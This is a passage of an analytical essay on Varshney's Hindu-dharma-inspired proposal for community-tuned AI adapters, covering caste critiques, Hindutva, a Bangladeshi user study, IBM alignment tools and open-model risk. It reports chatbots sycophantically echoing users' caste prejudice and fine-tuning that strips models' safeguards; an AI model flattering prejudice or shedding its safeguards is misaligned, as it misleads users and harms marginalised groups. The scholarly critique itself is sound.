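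A story that Varshney takes from the *Mahābhārata* illustrates the problem. The royal teacher Droṇa refuses to teach archery to Ekalavya, a youth from one of the tribal peoples now called Adivasis. Ekalavya teaches himself in front of a statue of Droṇa and becomes the best archer in the world. Droṇa then demands his right thumb as a teacher's fee, and Ekalavya cuts it off. Varshney takes the story to mean that open knowledge is still colonial if using it requires too much, for instance in computing power. But Droṇa turned Ekalavya away because of his birth, before he asked for a fee, and cheaper computing does not help with that kind of exclusion.

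Varshney raises the caste objection himself. He grants that readers may see his account of Hinduism as idyllic, and he mentions the oppression of Dalits and Adivasis and patriarchal texts such as the *Manusmṛti*. He replies by quoting a 2008 essay by the Indian writer Siddhartha, who warns against throwing out the baby with the bath water. In the online version, Irenees' *Open-source Hinduism* (2009), Siddhartha argues that "caste and gender can today be separated from Hinduism". He points to a Dalit president of India, a Dalit chief justice and a Dalit woman who became chief minister of Uttar Pradesh. He also cites low-caste poet-saints and the movement of Basava, who abolished caste among his followers centuries ago.

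The saints and Basava's movement are good evidence that Hindus have criticised caste from within their religion. The modern careers are weaker evidence. Siddhartha concedes that it is "highly debatable" whether Hinduism contributed to them at all, or whether most of the credit belongs to secularism and the followers of B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution. Varshney does not mention this concession. Even if caste can be separated from Hinduism, he would still have to say which facts about a person's station may create duties.

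Pardeep Singh Attri, who teaches at the University of Bath, takes the objection further in ThePrint's *Faith-tech wears the mask of decolonisation. It's Brahminical revival*. The article is about Indian start-ups that sell scripture apps and streamed temple visits, and it does not mention Varshney. Attri charges that these companies present the texts of the priestly Brahmin castes as everyone's heritage, although upper castes forbade Dalits to hear the Vedas or learn Sanskrit. He cites Ambedkar's argument that the *Gītā* endorsed the caste order by telling people to follow their svadharma, or own duty. Varshney uses viśeṣa-dharma instead of svadharma, partly because it is the exact counterpart of sādhāraṇa-dharma. Ambedkar's criticism still applies, because duties still depend on station.

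Attri also rejects the idea of ancient knowledge as an "open-source utopia". He argues that upper-caste families shared scripture among themselves and kept others out by ritual prohibition. This is a serious difficulty for Varshney's central metaphor. Varshney quotes the politician Shashi Tharoor, who compares Hindu thought to a vast library in which no book goes out of print, but for much of Indian history most people could not enter the library. Attri asks whose traditions people are reviving, and whether investors would be as patient with ventures based on Dalit thought. He does not conclude that Hindu philosophy is useless.

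A community's own hierarchy also makes it hard to find out what its members value. In *Value Alignment in the Global South*, a workshop paper about Dalits and Adivasis, Ghoshal, Brandao and Abu-Salma (2025) argue that entrenched hierarchies affect people's ability to process and express information about their own values. They propose drawing out those values with Ambedkar's and Amartya Sen's ideas of justice and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description", which records actions together with their meaning for the people involved. They criticize conventional value alignment, and their abstract does not name Varshney, but their argument bears on his second requirement, that values come from the communities where a model will operate. If a village council supplies the values, the model may learn what the council's dominant families want.

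### Hindutva in the 2024 versions

Hindu nationalists also say they are freeing India from Western ideas, so anyone making a decolonial argument based on Hinduism needs to explain how it differs from theirs. In January 2024, Varshney listed Hindutva among the modern movements that had reduced an argumentative tradition to a single faith on the colonisers' model. In a footnote, he reported a comparison between the rise of Hindu nationalism and the early Jim Crow South.

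The same version twice quoted J. Sai Deepak's 2021 book *India, that is Bharat*. Deepak argues that the demand for a single authoritative book was a Christian expectation, which colonisers used to discredit native faiths. He also says that Hindu reformers accepted this framework, and that the colonial state then tolerated only practices based in scripture. In the May version, Varshney removed the Deepak quotations and condemned Hindutva's use of decolonial theory, citing Dheepa Sundaram and Annapurna Menon, whose article is titled *Debunking Hindutva Appropriation of Decolonial Thought*.

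Ranganathan gives a philosophical basis for this separation. He argues that Hindu nationalism relies on two Western ideas, the nation and a Hinduism defined by shared beliefs, and that it denies the room for dissent that existed before colonial rule. Someone can therefore defend the older tradition while opposing the movement. He adds that many ordinary Hindus hear criticism of Hindutva, which means "being Hindu", as criticism of themselves.

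The separation works better in an argument than it would in practice. A Hindutva organisation is a community with values, and Varshney's requirements would let it tune a model to them. His condemnation would not prevent this, but an enforceable rule of non-harm might. This is another reason he needs to say how far the common duties limit the particular ones.

### Which Hinduism AI systems represent

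*Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (Das, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) does not cite Varshney, but it reports what practising Hindus think of AI's treatment of their religion. The study ran from June 2024 to April 2026 in Bangladesh, where Hindus are a minority of about 13 million. The researchers interviewed ten men and five women, aged 25 to 63 and from different castes, for about 40 minutes each, and then looked for recurring themes.

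Some participants found the systems useful. A 52-year-old woman who knew little scripture asked for verses that fitted her troubles at work and at home. A 31-year-old man, whom caste rules barred from touching certain scriptures, used AI as a "loophole" to learn what they contained, though he was not sure how accurate the answers were. His case counts against Attri's pessimism, since technology can help people get around a ritual prohibition as well as repackage the texts behind it.

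Others complained that the systems favoured one kind of Hinduism. One man said they usually answered in the style of popular devotion, with stories about gods in human form, and neglected Advaita, a philosophy in which the self is not separate from a formless ultimate reality. Another participant asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, and got an answer about the god Rama. An image generator gave a Brahmin a turban that one man had never seen on a Brahmin in Bangladesh. Some of the distortions looked Western, such as a pale Rama, whom scripture describes as dark. Others reflected the dominant Hinduism of India, so removing Western bias alone would not satisfy these users.

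The most worrying example concerned caste. When one participant asked about it, the system's answer based caste on "qualities and duties". He called this idealistic and unlike caste as people in Bangladesh experience it. Some participants said that different prompts could make a system reproduce the assumption that caste comes from birth. Das and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. A model that adapts to context could therefore adapt to a user's prejudice.

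They recommend what they call interpretive alignment, in which a system identifies the tradition behind an answer, offers several readings where Hindus disagree, and acknowledges how people experience caste. The system should also avoid speaking as a god, which several participants found close to blasphemous. In Varshney's approach, by contrast, the system selects values to suit the context and answers from them. On contested religious questions, showing the disagreement seems closer to the argumentative tradition he admires.

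The study is small, and Das and colleagues say they did not intend its findings to generalise. Participants described their own encounters with various systems over nearly two years, while the technology changed a great deal, and nobody put the same questions to each model, so the interviews cannot show how often these failures occur. But even fifteen Hindus from one country and language region disagree with the version of Hinduism the systems present, and sometimes with each other, so anyone who tunes a model to "Hindu values" will have to choose among their views.

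## The proposed system of open models and adapters, and what has been built since 2024

Varshney proposes letting groups that disagree about values make their own versions of a model, and he sets four requirements for such a system. Three are his kinds of openness: developers may tune the model to local regulations and their users' norms; the values come from the communities it serves; and those values need not be commands. The fourth is that neither money nor social obstacles prevent communities and developers from tuning the model. He draws this requirement from the story of Ekalavya, the archer who gives up his thumb in return for his knowledge. The social obstacles he mentions include lack of education and gatekeeping in open-source projects, which cheaper hardware would not fix.

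Varshney's example of a community adapting a model is UlizaLlama. Jacaranda Health, which runs a maternal health service in East Africa, further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kiswahili, then tuned it to answer questions about health, farming and other local subjects. This work adapted the model to a language and to local knowledge more than to moral values.

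### How the design works

The system starts from an open base model. Knowledge engineers turn a community's texts, stories, rituals or art into training examples. This is the least developed step, and Varshney admits that many questions remain about how to infer values from metaphor. An adapter is trained on the examples, and the community puts it in a shared library where others can use or revise it. An orchestrator receives each question with a structured description of the social context, such as the user's needs, beliefs and relationships, and selects one or more adapters for the answer.

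The adapters use a technique called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are grids of learned numbers. If W is one of them, the adapted version is

W′ = W + BA

Training leaves W alone and adjusts only B and A, two thin matrices. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W. Their product is the same size as W and can change every weight in it, but only in combinations of eight basic patterns.

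This restriction reduces the computing needed to train an adapter, but may also limit how much the adapter can change a model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues judged that only new pre-training would shift the value of tradition in Qwen 2.5. If they are right, a community that cares about tradition may need more than an adapter.

Since W stays the same, one copy of the base model can serve many communities, with a different adapter for each request. The orchestrator can also add several adapters at once.

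Varshney proposes choosing among them with a contextual bandit, a method that learns from feedback which choice suits which context. It observes the context, picks an option and receives a score for that option only, so it has to keep trying options that look worse to learn how they would score. Earlier alignment research had demonstrated such an orchestrator, but in 2024 he knew of none for LLMs.

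### An invented example: two clinics

Suppose two clinics share a base model. Doctors at the first tell patients a diagnosis before anyone else, while doctors at the second usually tell the family first, and the relatives decide together how the patient should hear it. Each clinic has trained an adapter on its guidelines and on stories about good and bad care. A doctor at each clinic then asks the model how to handle the same case, a 70-year-old woman with advanced cancer whose son does not want her to know.

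At first the orchestrator tries both adapters at both clinics, and doctors rate the answers from 0 to 1. After a few hundred questions on such matters, the average ratings might be:

| | Patient-first adapter | Family-first adapter |
|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Second clinic | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The orchestrator now usually applies the patient-first adapter at the first clinic. The doctor there gets advice to ask the woman how much she wants to know, and to explain to her son that the decision is hers. The doctor at the second clinic gets advice to meet the relatives and plan the conversation with them. But if the orchestrator still tries the lower-rated adapter on one question in twenty, the second clinic will sometimes get advice to overrule the family, and such experiments are riskier in a cancer ward than in a film recommender.

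The doctors supplied all the feedback here. Patients might have rated the answers differently, and the woman herself may want to know. The context description could include her wishes, but someone would have to decide to ask her and to put her answer ahead of the clinic's custom. Varshney does not specify who supplies the feedback or who speaks for a community.

The averages also hide disagreement. If 70% of the second clinic's patients want the family told first and 30% do not, the orchestrator will learn to follow the majority unless its context description distinguishes the two groups. Varshney criticizes standard RLHF for the same problem on a larger scale.

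It is also unclear how anyone would know whether the system worked. Varshney acknowledges that no benchmarks exist for context-specific harms. He considers karma, the Hindu idea that deeds earn merit or demerit, as a model for evaluation, but finds few explanations in the tradition of how merit and demerit are calculated. In his design, the test questions and expected answers come from the same knowledge-engineering step as the training examples. If the engineers misunderstood a community, the tests and the training examples would contain the same mistake, and the model would pass despite it.

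### What IBM researchers built

*Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024), which Varshney co-wrote, describes tools for the tuning part of the design. Components called Framers turn a policy document into training data, Instructors train a model on that data, and Auditors test the result.

Their trial used IBM's Business Conduct Guidelines, a 46-page document with 306 enforceable policies. Language models expanded a small set of examples from it into 100,000, and about 76,000 of these went into training an IBM Granite model. In one test question, an imagined employee asks what inside information about IBM's new venture fund he can send to his brother, who runs an AI start-up. The untuned model only defined inside information, while the tuned model answered "None" and explained why. The paper gives a few such comparisons but no scores.

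The demonstration by Achintalwar and colleagues is some evidence that developers can tune an open model to a particular document without writing most of the training data by hand. But the document they used was an employer's explicit instructions to its staff. They left fables and folklore to future work, and their demonstration did not include choosing between conflicting values.

They also say that China's legal requirement for generated content to reflect core socialist values can be valid, depending on context. They add that they may not agree with all their examples and should not impose their own values on "end-communities". This treats a government's demand as the community's own choice, which is the largest-scale case of the problem of who speaks for a community.

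In *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (2024), Varshney and other researchers generated training examples and preference pairs from ordinary documents, so that a model could learn the values a text implies as well as those it states. They report better results than with other techniques. The method comes closer to accepting values expressed in forms other than commands, although it still relies on written documents.

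### Combining values

In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024) worked on serving several values at once. They trained five copies of a 12-billion-parameter open model, one each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A classifier for each value scored the answers during training. The share of answers that fitted the intended value rose from 74% to 98% for loyalty and from 75% to 97% for care. The same classifiers produced these figures, so the gains mainly confirm that the models learned to satisfy the classifiers.

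Another model then combined the five answers into one, using a "moral profile", a list of numbers for how strongly the user holds each value. Its answers shared more wording with human-written reference answers than the Llama 2 models' answers did. The comparison was uneven because the combining model had trained on about 91,000 examples from the same dataset, while the Llama models had only a prompt with a few examples. Running several models at once also takes a lot of memory, as Dognin and colleagues acknowledge, and this makes the system less affordable.

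In August 2026, Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, replaced the combining model with a selection procedure. They trained an adapter for each of the same five values on a single graphics processor, which supports Varshney's claim that adapters are affordable. The procedure then has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-nano splits the five answers into short moral claims.
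2. A classifier scores every pair of claims on each of the five values.
3. The program combines the five sets of scores in 104 ways, keeps the five most diverse results and repeats this for up to six rounds.
4. GPT-4.1-nano turns the highest-ranked pair into an answer.

The method scored 0.910 for similarity in meaning to the reference answers, compared with 0.873 and 0.875 for two versions of the earlier system. But a pair of claims picked at random scored 0.883, so the method's way of selecting claims accounts for only part of the gain. Brevity probably helped, since the reference answers are usually short and using two pairs of claims instead of one lowered the score. Wu and colleagues did no human evaluation, which they call essential for future work.

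This method suits Varshney's aims poorly in two ways. It takes no description of the user, so it cannot give the two clinics different advice. The final wording also comes from GPT-4.1-nano, a closed model made by OpenAI, one of the companies whose control he wants to escape.

Weighting values by context can also rank an action first when none of the values does. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) studies how to combine moral theories when circumstances make some of them less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outcome-based theory rates action A at 10 and B at 8, while a duty-based theory rates A at 2 and B at 1. A's outcomes are hard to predict, so for A the outcome-based theory gets a weight of 0.1 and the duty-based theory gets 0.9. For B, each gets 0.5. The totals are 2.8 for A and 4.5 for B, so B wins even though both theories prefer A.

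Szabo and Modgil argue that this is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in each group reverses when the groups are combined, and that it is not necessarily an error. A community might still object if an orchestrator gave its adapters more weight on some answers than on others and, as a result, chose an answer that every adapter ranked below the same alternative.

### Dharma as a category and as code

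*Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) gives the two kinds of dharma new names. "Semantic" alignment (sādhāraṇa-dharma) covers duties that hold in all contexts, such as not stealing. "Episodic" alignment (viśeṣa-dharma) covers duties tied to a time, place or relationship, such as getting a manager's approval before booking a flight. Developers would train the general duties into the model in advance and add the particular ones through adapters when a question arrives. The paper also classifies alignment by what a model learns (knowledge, skills or behaviour) and by its audience, from one person to all of humanity.

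The paper reports no experiment. It mainly suggests handling conflict by narrowing the scope until few disagreements remain. That may work for an office, but most families could not narrow the scope far enough. The paper's example is an imagined mental health counsellor that stresses individual therapy in the United States and family and social harmony in China. In China, relatives might also be able to see its output. Giving each country one character comes close to the essentialism that Varshney's 2024 paper lists among the mechanisms of colonial AI. It could also harm a patient in China who wants privacy from relatives.

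*ArGen* (Madan, 2025) cites Varshney and uses rewards based on dharmic principles to train a small medical assistant built on Llama 3.2. Language models scored the assistant's answers for ahiṃsā (here, medical safety), dharma and helpfulness, and code cancelled the reward for answers that strayed too far from medicine. On 100 difficult medical scenarios judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the dharma score rose from 0.56 to 0.96 and the ahiṃsā score from 0.77 to 0.81. Helpfulness fell from 0.60 to 0.55, although Gemini, the judge used in training, scored helpfulness slightly higher than before.

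"Dharma" here means staying on the subject. A patient who asks about a persistent cough and a phone plan gets advice about the cough and a polite refusal on the phone plan. Any company might want the same from a customer service bot. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of weights for the three principles. The reported totals fit only the set that gives staying on the subject the largest weight, 40%, and safety 30%.

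Madan acknowledges that the principles reflect one person's understanding and do not represent any community, and recommends formal consultation before any real use. In the experiment, closed models from Google and Anthropic judged whether an answer met the standard of non-harm.

The values in these projects came from sources such as IBM's conduct rules, an annotated dataset and one engineer's reading of a tradition. No community outside a company set them. None of the projects tested an orchestrator that learns from feedback which community's adapter to apply, although that is the part meant to make the design contextual.

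### One design for every use

Peter and Devlin accept Varshney's critique and see the adapter library as a concrete way to give communities power over models. They object that he presents the library as a "one-size-fits-all solution" without specifying where it would and would not work well. They develop two fictional cases to show the difference.

One is a chatbot that helps citizens compare parties before an election. Every voter should see a range of reasonable positions, drawn from trusted sources and presented consistently. RLHF makes a model's answers less varied. This is usually a fault, but here it could help keep the answers consistent. Parties, citizens and independent monitors would agree on one design, with a central authority to settle deadlocks. If each party trained its own model, voters might hear only what they already believed. Peter and Devlin concede that only wealthier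 democracies may be able to afford RLHF.

The other case concerns video game characters whom players meet but do not control. Studios often portray minorities through stereotypes. A community could instead train an adapter that represents how its members speak and behave, license it to studios, and withdraw the licence if a storyline offended them. Members who disagreed could make their own version. Adapters suit this case because the characters do not all need to agree.

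They see limits even here. Adding an adapter for "elderly" to one for "working class" may not produce a believable elderly working-class person, and it could give a studio an excuse not to consult real ones. Some communities might also use their adapters to promote violence, so studios may have to moderate the results, which would return the final decision to a company.

Neither case is an experiment, but the election chatbot shows a gap in Varshney's design, which works best when people with different values can use different versions of a model. Voters have to share an election, much as people have to share a school or a court. He could add an adapter that presents several views, but the relevant community would then be the whole electorate, and his design has no procedure for settling its disagreements about what the adapter should contain.

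### The safety of open models

If any community can change a model's values, anyone can also remove its safeguards. Varshney gives an "uncensored" version of Llama 2 as an example of alignment being undone. Qi and colleagues, whose experiment he cites, found that even fine-tuning without harmful intent can weaken a model's safeguards, so a community could weaken them by accident.

Varshney replies, following Bommasani and colleagues (2023), that open models pose negligible marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people could already do with search engines, books and closed models. This comparison is sensible, but its result depends on what the models can do. The strongest open models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023 and can carry out long programming tasks with little help, which makes them useful to people who attack computer systems. Because the reply rests on a judgement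 about the models of 2023, it no longer works as a general defence of open release.

The risk of misuse does not mean companies must keep every model closed. Much of what communities may want to change, such as who hears a diagnosis first, has little to do with dangerous abilities. A developer could leave detailed material on weapons and computer intrusion out of the training data before releasing the weights, so that fine-tuning would have fewer dangerous abilities to restore. This protection is incomplete because others could train the model on the missing material, and nobody can recall downloaded weights.

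It would also mean the developer had decided what no community may have. Varshney could defend that decision as part of the common duty of non-harm, but he would then have to stop dismissing arguments for such controls as paternalistic.
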